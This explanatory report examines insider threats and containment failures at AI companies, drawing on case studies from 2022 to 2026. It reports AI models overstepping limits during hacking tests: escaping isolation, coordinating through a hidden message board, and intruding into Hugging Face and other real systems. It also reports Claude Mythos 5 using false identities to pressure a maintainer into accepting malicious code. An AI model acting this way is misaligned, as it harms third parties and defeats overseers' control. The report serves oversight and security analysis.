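In a newer and possibly more serious case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI had found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no security camera when the device was installed. OpenAI told Tucker (2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*) that it had seen no sign that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later disclosed his contacts with a Saudi royal, and a court ordered his detention, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi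 Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). The charge has not been proven, and it is not publicly known what the device captured or for whom.

### The record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. Weights have still reached the public without the developer's permission, in the LLaMA and miqu leaks. Bengio and colleagues probably did not count these as theft because Meta and Mistral had willingly given out the weights, and somebody then passed them on in breach of the terms. The distinction makes no difference for containment, because leaked weights are as impossible to recall as stolen ones.

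The other cases fit easily. The Mythos group was able to use a model, Anthropic and OpenAI exposed drafts, code and names, and Ding took documents about infrastructure.

No confirmed case seems to have become public between then and early December 2026, although similar incidents have. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). This counts as a case by RAND's broad standard, though distillation doesn't require an insider.

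Outsiders also broke into Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. The second time, they got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and took datasets and other "AI-related data", according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. That description is too vague to show whether they took any models. The distillation campaigns did not depend on a careless or contrarian insider, and neither did the Fireworks breaches, on the published account. Both count against the idea that people with access are the only weak point in otherwise strong defences.

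### Cases that stay hidden

Most of these incidents became public because someone wanted an audience or because outsiders could see the mistake. Whoever leaked LLaMA and miqu published them, and the Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration. Staff who disclose something for safety reasons also usually want the public to know. Spies try to stay hidden, and Google took a year and a half to detect Ding despite its extensive logging. It might have taken longer if he had not started uploading again.

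This can badly distort the mix of insiders that the public sees. If, to use invented numbers, half of all curious leakers came to light but only one quiet thief in 20 did, a public record of two curious leakers and one thief would imply four actual curious leakers and 20 actual thieves. Curiosity and carelessness may be more common than malice in AI companies, as the cases above suggest, but a list of known cases can't establish that.

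Companies also choose much of what outsiders learn. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information is rarely detailed enough to give real assurance about AI systems, or to show whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies send most of their evidence on insider threats to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. That is sensible, but it means the public might not learn much more from better reporting.

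Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show what share of insiders misuse their access. Nobody outside Anthropic and its vendors knows how many contractors had the same permission as the member of the Discord group and never went looking for Mythos. One rule-breaker among 20 contractors would be a reason to examine how the vendor picks its people, but one among 2,000 would be roughly what anyone should expect, and the better remedy would be to cut the number of permissions. The reports also leave out the attempts that a control stopped, so they can't show how often the controls work.

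## Case reports: unapproved changes and test environments left open

Containment can also fail without a leak of weights or code, when someone edits a model's instructions without approval, leaves a test network connected to the internet, or sees an alarm and lets the test continue. Companies have published more about some of these failures than about most leaks, including, in one case, what the staff on duty advised.

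### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, answers posts on Musk's social network, X. xAI gives it standing instructions through a system prompt. The prompt is ordinary text, so an employee who can edit it can within minutes change the answers millions of people get, without changing the model's weights.

In February 2025, users who got Grok to display its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it after users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk had played no part, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. By his account, one employee could change a public product's prompt without anyone else's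 approval, whatever xAI's review rules were at the time.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated posts, some of them about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes and made an unauthorised change directing the bot to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that no employee could edit them without review, and to staff a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

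Many outsiders were sceptical. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been making similar claims in public, so the edit matched his opinions, just as the February edit had protected his reputation. xAI did not name the employee, announce any discipline or explain how the edit got past review. Some of Grok's replies stated that its creators had told it to treat the genocide as real, but chatbots often give wrong accounts of their own instructions, so these replies are weak evidence. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered either edit.

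The right remedy depends on who was behind the change. If an engineer slipped the line in alone, they were a contrarian insider, and software that blocks any edit without a second person's approval would probably have stopped them. If someone senior requested it, the second person would have been approving an order from above, so the check would have added little.

Publishing the prompts helps in either case because outsiders can object to a bad line, but they still can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. In July 2025, with the new measures supposedly in place, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed an update to code that fed the bot. The update had been live for 16 hours, and this time xAI did not call the change unauthorised.

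### An intern accused of sabotage

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a model's training. It later alleged that he had been unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources, and that he had written and altered code to attack colleagues' training jobs over several weeks. In November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and an apology. According to ByteDance, he denied the attacks and blamed another intern.

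According to rumours on Chinese social media, the damage involved more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had affected a research project, not its commercial products or main language models. The dismissal and the lawsuit are established, but the claims about motive, method and the size of the loss come mostly from ByteDance, which was suing the accused and had an interest in reassuring its customers.

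If ByteDance is right, he was a malicious insider with a grievance. He was also capable, and a hiring process that looks for talent would not have turned him away. That December, a paper he was first author of won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The alleged damage in the ByteDance case was wasted work, which a company can redo. Somebody with the same access could do worse by training a backdoor into a model, so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. Reese and colleagues found that statistical checks on a model's weights get much less effective as models grow, and that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be sure the model is clean. Nobody has accused the intern of planting a backdoor, but the case is still a reason to control who can alter a training job.

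### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

No one seems to have meant to break a rule in the cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, had built hacking exercises for Anthropic in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. The machines were online, although Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and adds that neither knew about it until July.

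OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. Three models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In four of the runs, a model entered the systems of the same organisation, whose web domain happened to match the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

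The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. Once somebody searched for it, they found it in about a day.

Anthropic listed the checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Nobody had tested every route to the internet before the runs or watched the logs in real time, and both companies could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The models' instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, concedes that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

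The check before the start would have been the most useful of these. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of picking at least one of the six bad ones, and a 10% sample would have raised that chance only to 47%. But the open connection was there whether or not a model used it, so an engineer could have found it by trying to load a web page.

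From early April, Anthropic had been working across the company to harden its defences, and it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By its own account, that effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The effort went to the places where the company kept things worth stealing. A practice network full of invented companies held nothing of that kind, so it looked harmless, and it was easy to forget that the danger came from the model being tested there.

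Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. All four incidents came from exercises built by Irregular.

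### How far it was an operational failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test). It argued that the models had not broken out of any containment. They had used an open connection after being told that none existed, and had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

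Anthropic partly withdrew this reading on 9 September. Its researchers had gone back to the records, restarted the models from various points and changed the evidence given to them. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change the behavior of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, until that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic regretted using what its models had written to make strong claims about what they believed.

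It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off as intended. Both judgements can be true, since the models' recklessness did harm through a connection that should have been closed. If a company fixes only its network settings, another configuration mistake could let reckless models do similar harm.

Some security specialists criticised the companies for failing to design their test environments securely, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm normally checks an invented company name against real companies and websites, but that this time the check missed a little-known domain. It also says that the firm's tests usually have to be done in 48 to 72 hours. Irregular doesn't blame the deadline, but people tend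 to cut short jobs like checking every route out of a complicated network when time is tight.

Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. Irregular may be referring only to the mistaken name. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, which could help explain why the two companies had different ideas about whether these machines were online. Neither company has published the messages or documents in which the misunderstanding arose.

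Irregular's other customers had the same problem. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, collects statements from OpenAI, Meta and Google about real systems that their models entered during Irregular's tests. Google had known since July but said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked in September. Its stated reason was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Four leading developers had relied on one contractor's settings, a common-mode error of the kind Sagan warned about, and each could have discovered it with its own check.

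The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access for two hacking challenges. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI announced its own incident. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, the models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people. The institute believes that no harm resulted. The staff made no mistake in the settings and followed the plan, but the people who wrote it had underestimated the models.

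### What OpenAI's staff did with the warnings

In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself. The case is relevant to insider risk because OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the models in the preceding eight weeks.

In late May an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board. Copies of models that should have been working separately were communicating through it. The team also saw cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the leaders who later handled detection and response did not know about the message board or its significance. The report doesn't state whether the team told anyone, or whom it should have told.

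On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board again. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The activity then grew until it knocked out a shared internal service late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the route they had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by 8 July models were back on the internet by a different route. The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

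Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to investigate seriously, and on 20 July they realised that the intruder might be OpenAI's own.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and also admitted to weaknesses in how it escalated warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026) take a harsher view in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, arguing that OpenAI missed multiple chances, starting in May.

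The decision of 27 June looks worst because it came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is also the easiest to judge unfairly. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and Irregular points out that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in one. If such tests set off 500 alarms in a hypothetical year and one was serious, a responder who dismissed them all would be right 99.8% of the time and would grow steadily more confident, which is how the normalisation of deviance works. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had dismissed correctly.

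But these responders had more specific evidence than a generic alarm. They had found models passing messages to each other and using a shared service to move around the network, in a test where each model should have been working alone. Missing the problem was far more disruptive than the delay from stopping the run would have been. OpenAI later paused much of its training and, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

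OpenAI's new rule reverses the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. The people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule doesn't require them to be more perceptive than the staff on duty in June, but the company has to accept many pointless interruptions, and the rule will weaken if managers start complaining about them.

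Automated monitoring can also fail when people wrongly dismiss its warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

### Unknown flaws or human decisions

Staff carelessness plays only a small part in a rival explanation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the models escaped by combining flaws in widely used software that the software's maker did not know about. More training or vetting would not have led an OpenAI engineer to fix flaws that nobody had discovered, so a company with perfectly diligent staff could have suffered the same first escape.

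This explains the escape well, but not why the activity went on from late May to 19 July. The models reached the internet through unknown flaws, and people who had seen signs of this let the tests continue or restarted them. The clearest example is the restart on 7 July. Responders had closed the route they knew about without knowing what the May team had seen, and the models found another in about a day.

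Some of the weaknesses also came from OpenAI's own choices. Many research jobs shared one set of credentials for the internal service, contrary to the principle of least privilege. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. At least one of the flaws that models exploited inside OpenAI's network on 19 July was already public, so a patch or a workaround might have been possible by then.

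In the Anthropic incidents, the way out was a setting, not an unknown flaw in the isolation. They are fairly clear examples of people undoing a technical defence, though not a strong one, since it consisted of little more than that setting. The OpenAI case is mixed, because the technical defence failed first and people then failed to notice how badly. As models get better at finding flaws, the OpenAI pattern should become more common, and quick, cautious decisions by the people watching will matter more even if those people never misconfigure anything.

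### Individuals or the organisation

It is hard to find anyone in these cases who neatly fits the definition of a careless insider. Whoever left the connection open at Irregular comes closest. But Anthropic says it is making its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is probably the right view, because two companies ran many thousands of tests without making it anyone's job to confirm that the machines were offline. Replacing the person who set up the machines would not have closed that gap.

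OpenAI's on-call staff broke no published rule. They were entitled to give the advice they gave, but it turned out badly. The company's remedies also imply that the problem wasn't rule-breaking, since the new procedures set out when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Staff presumably lacked clear guidance on some of these points in June.

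Top executives may also bear some responsibility. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives months before the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

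If that account is accurate, two insiders did what a security team would want and the organisation overruled them. Vetting, training and two-person rules are meant to stop people from going against a company's decisions, so they offer no protection when the company itself decides to hurry.

The public record doesn't show how much blame belongs at each level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the staff on duty on 27 June thought the activity was harmless, or found it worrying but expected no thanks for stopping the test.

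## Case reports: staff who acted on conviction

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about testing kept to the company's own channels. Some people who think a rule or decision is wrong go further. Well-known government examples include Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. The AI industry has had only a handful of cases, none as drastic, and in the latest one the two sides disagree about whether anyone broke a rule.

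### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began chatting with LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, to test it for discriminatory or hateful speech. He came to believe that it was sentient, and in April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Google looked into the claim and rejected it.

Lemoine then went outside the company. He said he invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA, and that the model chose to retain the lawyer. He also said he had given documents to a US senator's office as evidence of religious discrimination at Google. Google put him on paid leave in early June for breaching confidentiality. A few days later he published a long transcript of conversations with the model, which he described as sharing a discussion he had had with a co-worker.

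Google dismissed him in July. It said it had reviewed his claim extensively and found it wholly unfounded, and that he had persistently violated "clear employment and data security policies", including the duty to protect product information.

Lemoine fits the definition of a contrarian insider because he knew the rule and broke it out of conviction. But very little escaped, since LaMDA's weights stayed on Google's machines. A month after dismissing him, Google began letting members of the public chat with a version of the model. The lawyer's visit came closest to a containment failure. If it happened as Lemoine described, an outsider used an unreleased model without Google's permission.

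A better internal channel would probably not have changed the outcome, because Lemoine had used the existing one and rejected the answer. Google could have reviewed his access to LaMDA once it was clear that he saw himself as the model's advocate. But that would have taken away part of his job for holding an opinion, and given the next person with an odd worry a reason to keep it private.

### Two dismissals in 2024

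The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had been on the safety team. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but OpenAI did not announce what either man was accused of leaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated that the leak might have concerned Q*, a secret reasoning project, mostly because the subject matched their research. Izmailov does not seem to have given his side publicly.

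Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. After a security incident, he shared it with some board members, and HR gave him a warning for it. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he thought was sensitive. He described this as normal practice at the company. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned again.

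In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz lists another possible reason from the same interview, Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He also notes that this is only one side of the story and that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. In July, OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

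The two accounts conflict mainly about OpenAI's motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner. He agrees that he sent a company document to outsiders, so OpenAI could cite a breach if its rules forbade this. To judge the motive, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for sharing the same document, and only OpenAI can say how it treated similar cases.

### The dismissals of October 2026

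OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). In a statement on 9 October, the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but it did not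 say which information or policies it meant.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October as a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they do not believe they ever went beyond their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Their stories have little in common.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently. He says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. OpenAI has not publicly connected the dismissals with METR.

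Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot problems in it. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

According to Wang, an executive gave her access to a mailbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. Messages from that mailbox appeared alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes, and no outsider was involved. If that is accurate, the company failed to apply least privilege, and Wang reported the consequence.

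A later report, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), says OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and discovered that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for the nonprofit Redwood Research at the time, used a setting that deletes messages automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says they were suspected of leaking model designs. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They also deny being the source for a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and they argue that the article damaged their own work.

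The Signal setting is weak evidence either way. Plenty of people use it out of habit, and a leaker would use it too. It also destroys messages that could clear an innocent person. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI had cited assessments by METR and Redwood as independent work on the Hugging Face incident. That makes regular contact between Redwood and OpenAI unsurprising, but it doesn't show that Greenblatt had permission to see any particular document.

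Much of the dispute is about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI says its policies were clear. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, the company was writing its policies as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Both accounts could be true, because a general ban on sharing confidential material can be clear even if nobody has decided what an outside investigator may see.

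Korbak and colleagues fear that their abrupt dismissal will make former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside safety organisations. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measure of the effect. But it is plausible, because staff who believe that Wang lost her job over an email she reported herself would have a reason to keep quiet if they opened the wrong email. OpenAI also has grounds for saying that it needs a high degree of trust, since in the same month the FBI arrested one of its engineers on a charge of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

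Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The facts have not been publicly established. The Democrats worried in the letter that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR would be one of four organisations working inside the company, although OpenAI can redact confidential material from their reports.

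OpenAI says three insiders knowingly broke its information rules. Two of them say they were doing their jobs as the company had defined them, and the third claims to have made a mistake and reported it. No one has publicly alleged that any of them released weights or gave anyone access to a restricted model. A count of insider incidents could therefore reasonably include all three, one or none.

### Telling disclosure from a containment failure

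An employer's confidentiality rule covers both training secrets and embarrassing emails, so breaking it doesn't show that containment failed. To judge that, it helps to ask what the person shared, who received it, whether anyone can undo the disclosure, and whether the company had a working way to raise the matter internally.

| Case | What the person shared | Recipient | Can anyone undo it? | Internal route |
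|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine, 2022 | Conversations with a model and, by his account, brief use of it | The public; a lawyer | Access yes, transcript no | He used it, and Google rejected his claim |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | By his account, an edited planning document | Three researchers | Partly, with so few copies | He took his security memo to the board and says he got a warning |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Disputed; in Wang's account, nothing | METR and other outside safety researchers | Depends on the content | They say they acted within their mandates |
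| Invented case: an employee posts weights online | The model itself | Everyone | No | Irrelevant to containment |

The first question should matter most. Publishing a dangerous model's weights breaks containment even if the motive is sincere and the company handled earlier complaints badly. A statement that the company skipped a promised safety test, by contrast, gives nobody a new capability. Neither published weights nor a published transcript can be recalled, but a transcript doesn't let its readers run the model, so irreversibility matters only in proportion to what recipients can do with the material.

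The harm a document can do depends partly on who receives it. A memo listing a company's unfixed security flaws does no harm if it goes to the board and probably little if it goes to a regulator, but it would help thieves if it were posted on a public website. A company could lower the risk by naming a few outside bodies that may receive such documents. The three researchers asked for something close to this when they urged OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external organisations.

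In June 2024, current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote an open letter about how employees should raise concerns, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, once one existed, but wanted to remain free to go public until then. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline run by the company meets only part of that demand, and its existence is little evidence of how complaints are handled. The employees who warned about testing before the Hugging Face incident took their concerns to top executives but did not persuade them.

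A disclosure can do well on one question of the test and badly on another. Suppose an employee tells a newspaper that a new training technique makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The public has a strong interest in knowing that. But if the article explains how the technique works, competitors can copy it, and the leak spreads the technique the employee was worried about. The test can't settle such a case, but it does show that a careful discloser would leave out how the technique works.

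### What the law protects

In the United States, someone who goes to a newspaper or an outside researcher has much less legal protection than someone who goes to a public authority. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked OpenAI about its whistleblower protections in 2024 to help judge whether federal intervention might be needed, but California acted before the federal government.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts and policies that would prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single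 incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and, on its wording, contractors. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem, but not to METR, Redwood or the press. Korbak, Wang and Balesni might well count as covered employees because of their work, and firing them for warning their managers of a catastrophic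 risk could be illegal. A dismissal for messaging an outside researcher would be much harder to challenge under this law.

An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior. Federal trade-secret law also grants immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither offers much protection to someone who wants to report a dangerous but lawful decision.

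A federal bill would close part of that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial danger, even if it had broken no law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let foreigners acquire advanced AI, a description that fits Aschenbrenner's memo fairly well. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

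The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is broader in that it can protect people who go public after the authorities fail to act, or when the danger is imminent. None of these laws gives anyone a right to publish model weights, and it is hard to imagine a sensible law that would.

### Attachment to models and belief in AI succession

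No insider is publicly known to have released a frontier model's weights out of attachment to the model or a belief that AI should succeed humanity. Nobody has established why LLaMA was leaked, and Mistral attributed the miqu leak to enthusiasm. The closest example is Lemoine, who hired a lawyer for a model, but nothing public suggests that he tried to copy the model.

Attachment to AI models is common. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Those users had no access to the weights. Staff may be less prone to attachment because they see a model's failures all day, or more prone because they spend longer with it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, partly in case the models' interests matter. The promise also removes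 one reason an employee might have for taking a copy to save the model.

Surveys show that many people take the idea of AI sentience seriously. In 2024 Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 published AI researchers when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median estimate was a 1% chance that they already did and a 25% chance that they would by 2034. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one in five American adults thought that some AI was already sentient. If researchers' views shift in line with their estimates, companies will employ many more people who think a model can be wronged. Most of them will presumably do nothing drastic, just as most people who think farm animals suffer don't break into farms.

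Some prominent people in AI defend succession. Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued in talks that AI succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. It is much less clear how many ordinary employees agree. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has recalled that of the AI professionals he talked to about human extinction, more than 5% thought it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and roughly another 5% thought it would be good. He was recalling conversations with people he happened to meet, and there seems to be no representative survey of frontier companies' staff on the question.

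A good survey could show how many of a company's staff believe in succession, but not how likely each believer is to act on it, and nobody has data on that. Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 staff believed in succession. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting on that belief in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 0.01%. Only believers who could get at the weights would add to this risk, which is an argument for keeping the group with access small whatever its members think. Screening for opinions would be a poor substitute, because strong views about AI's future are ordinary at OpenAI, where 394 employees signed a petition for pacing AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues.

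Staff might also act on a conviction that an AI model talked them into. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, describe five scenarios in which an AI system persuades someone to make a decision that weakens control over AI. In one, a lead security engineer helps take the weights out of the company. For each scenario, they multiply how often a risky decision comes up by the chance that it goes wrong and the damage if it does. The chance of persuasion depends in turn on whether the person discusses the decision with the AI, whether the AI tries to persuade them, and whether it succeeds.

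The scenario is invented, and the estimates behind it rest on little evidence. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts, who gave four of the five scenarios a median rating of "realistic" or better. But the experts disagreed so much about which was riskiest that almost every scenario received every rank from at least one of them. The sceptics doubted that a model could get past monitoring and keep up a long campaign.

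During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software to accept malicious code. It created one false identity to submit the code and another to endorse it, and it sent emails pressing for approval. Human vigilance stopped the attempt. The volunteer was an outsider dealing with strangers online, and an engineer who has worked with a helpful model for a year may be less suspicious. However, Levy and colleagues point out that a clumsy attempt can make people more wary.

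A two-person rule would help contain a model that had won over one engineer, but it would help less if the second approver asked the same model whether to approve.

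## Breach counts, staff surveys and experiments on human error

AI companies have had too few public cases to show how often insiders break controls, so the numbers have to come from studies of other insiders, hardly any of whom had access to a frontier model. Researchers have counted breaches at ordinary businesses, classified the motives of American spies, asked staff why they ignore security rules, and sent fake attacks to tens of thousands of employees.

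### What Verizon counts

The best-known yearly count is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, published in May. It covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers, supplied records.

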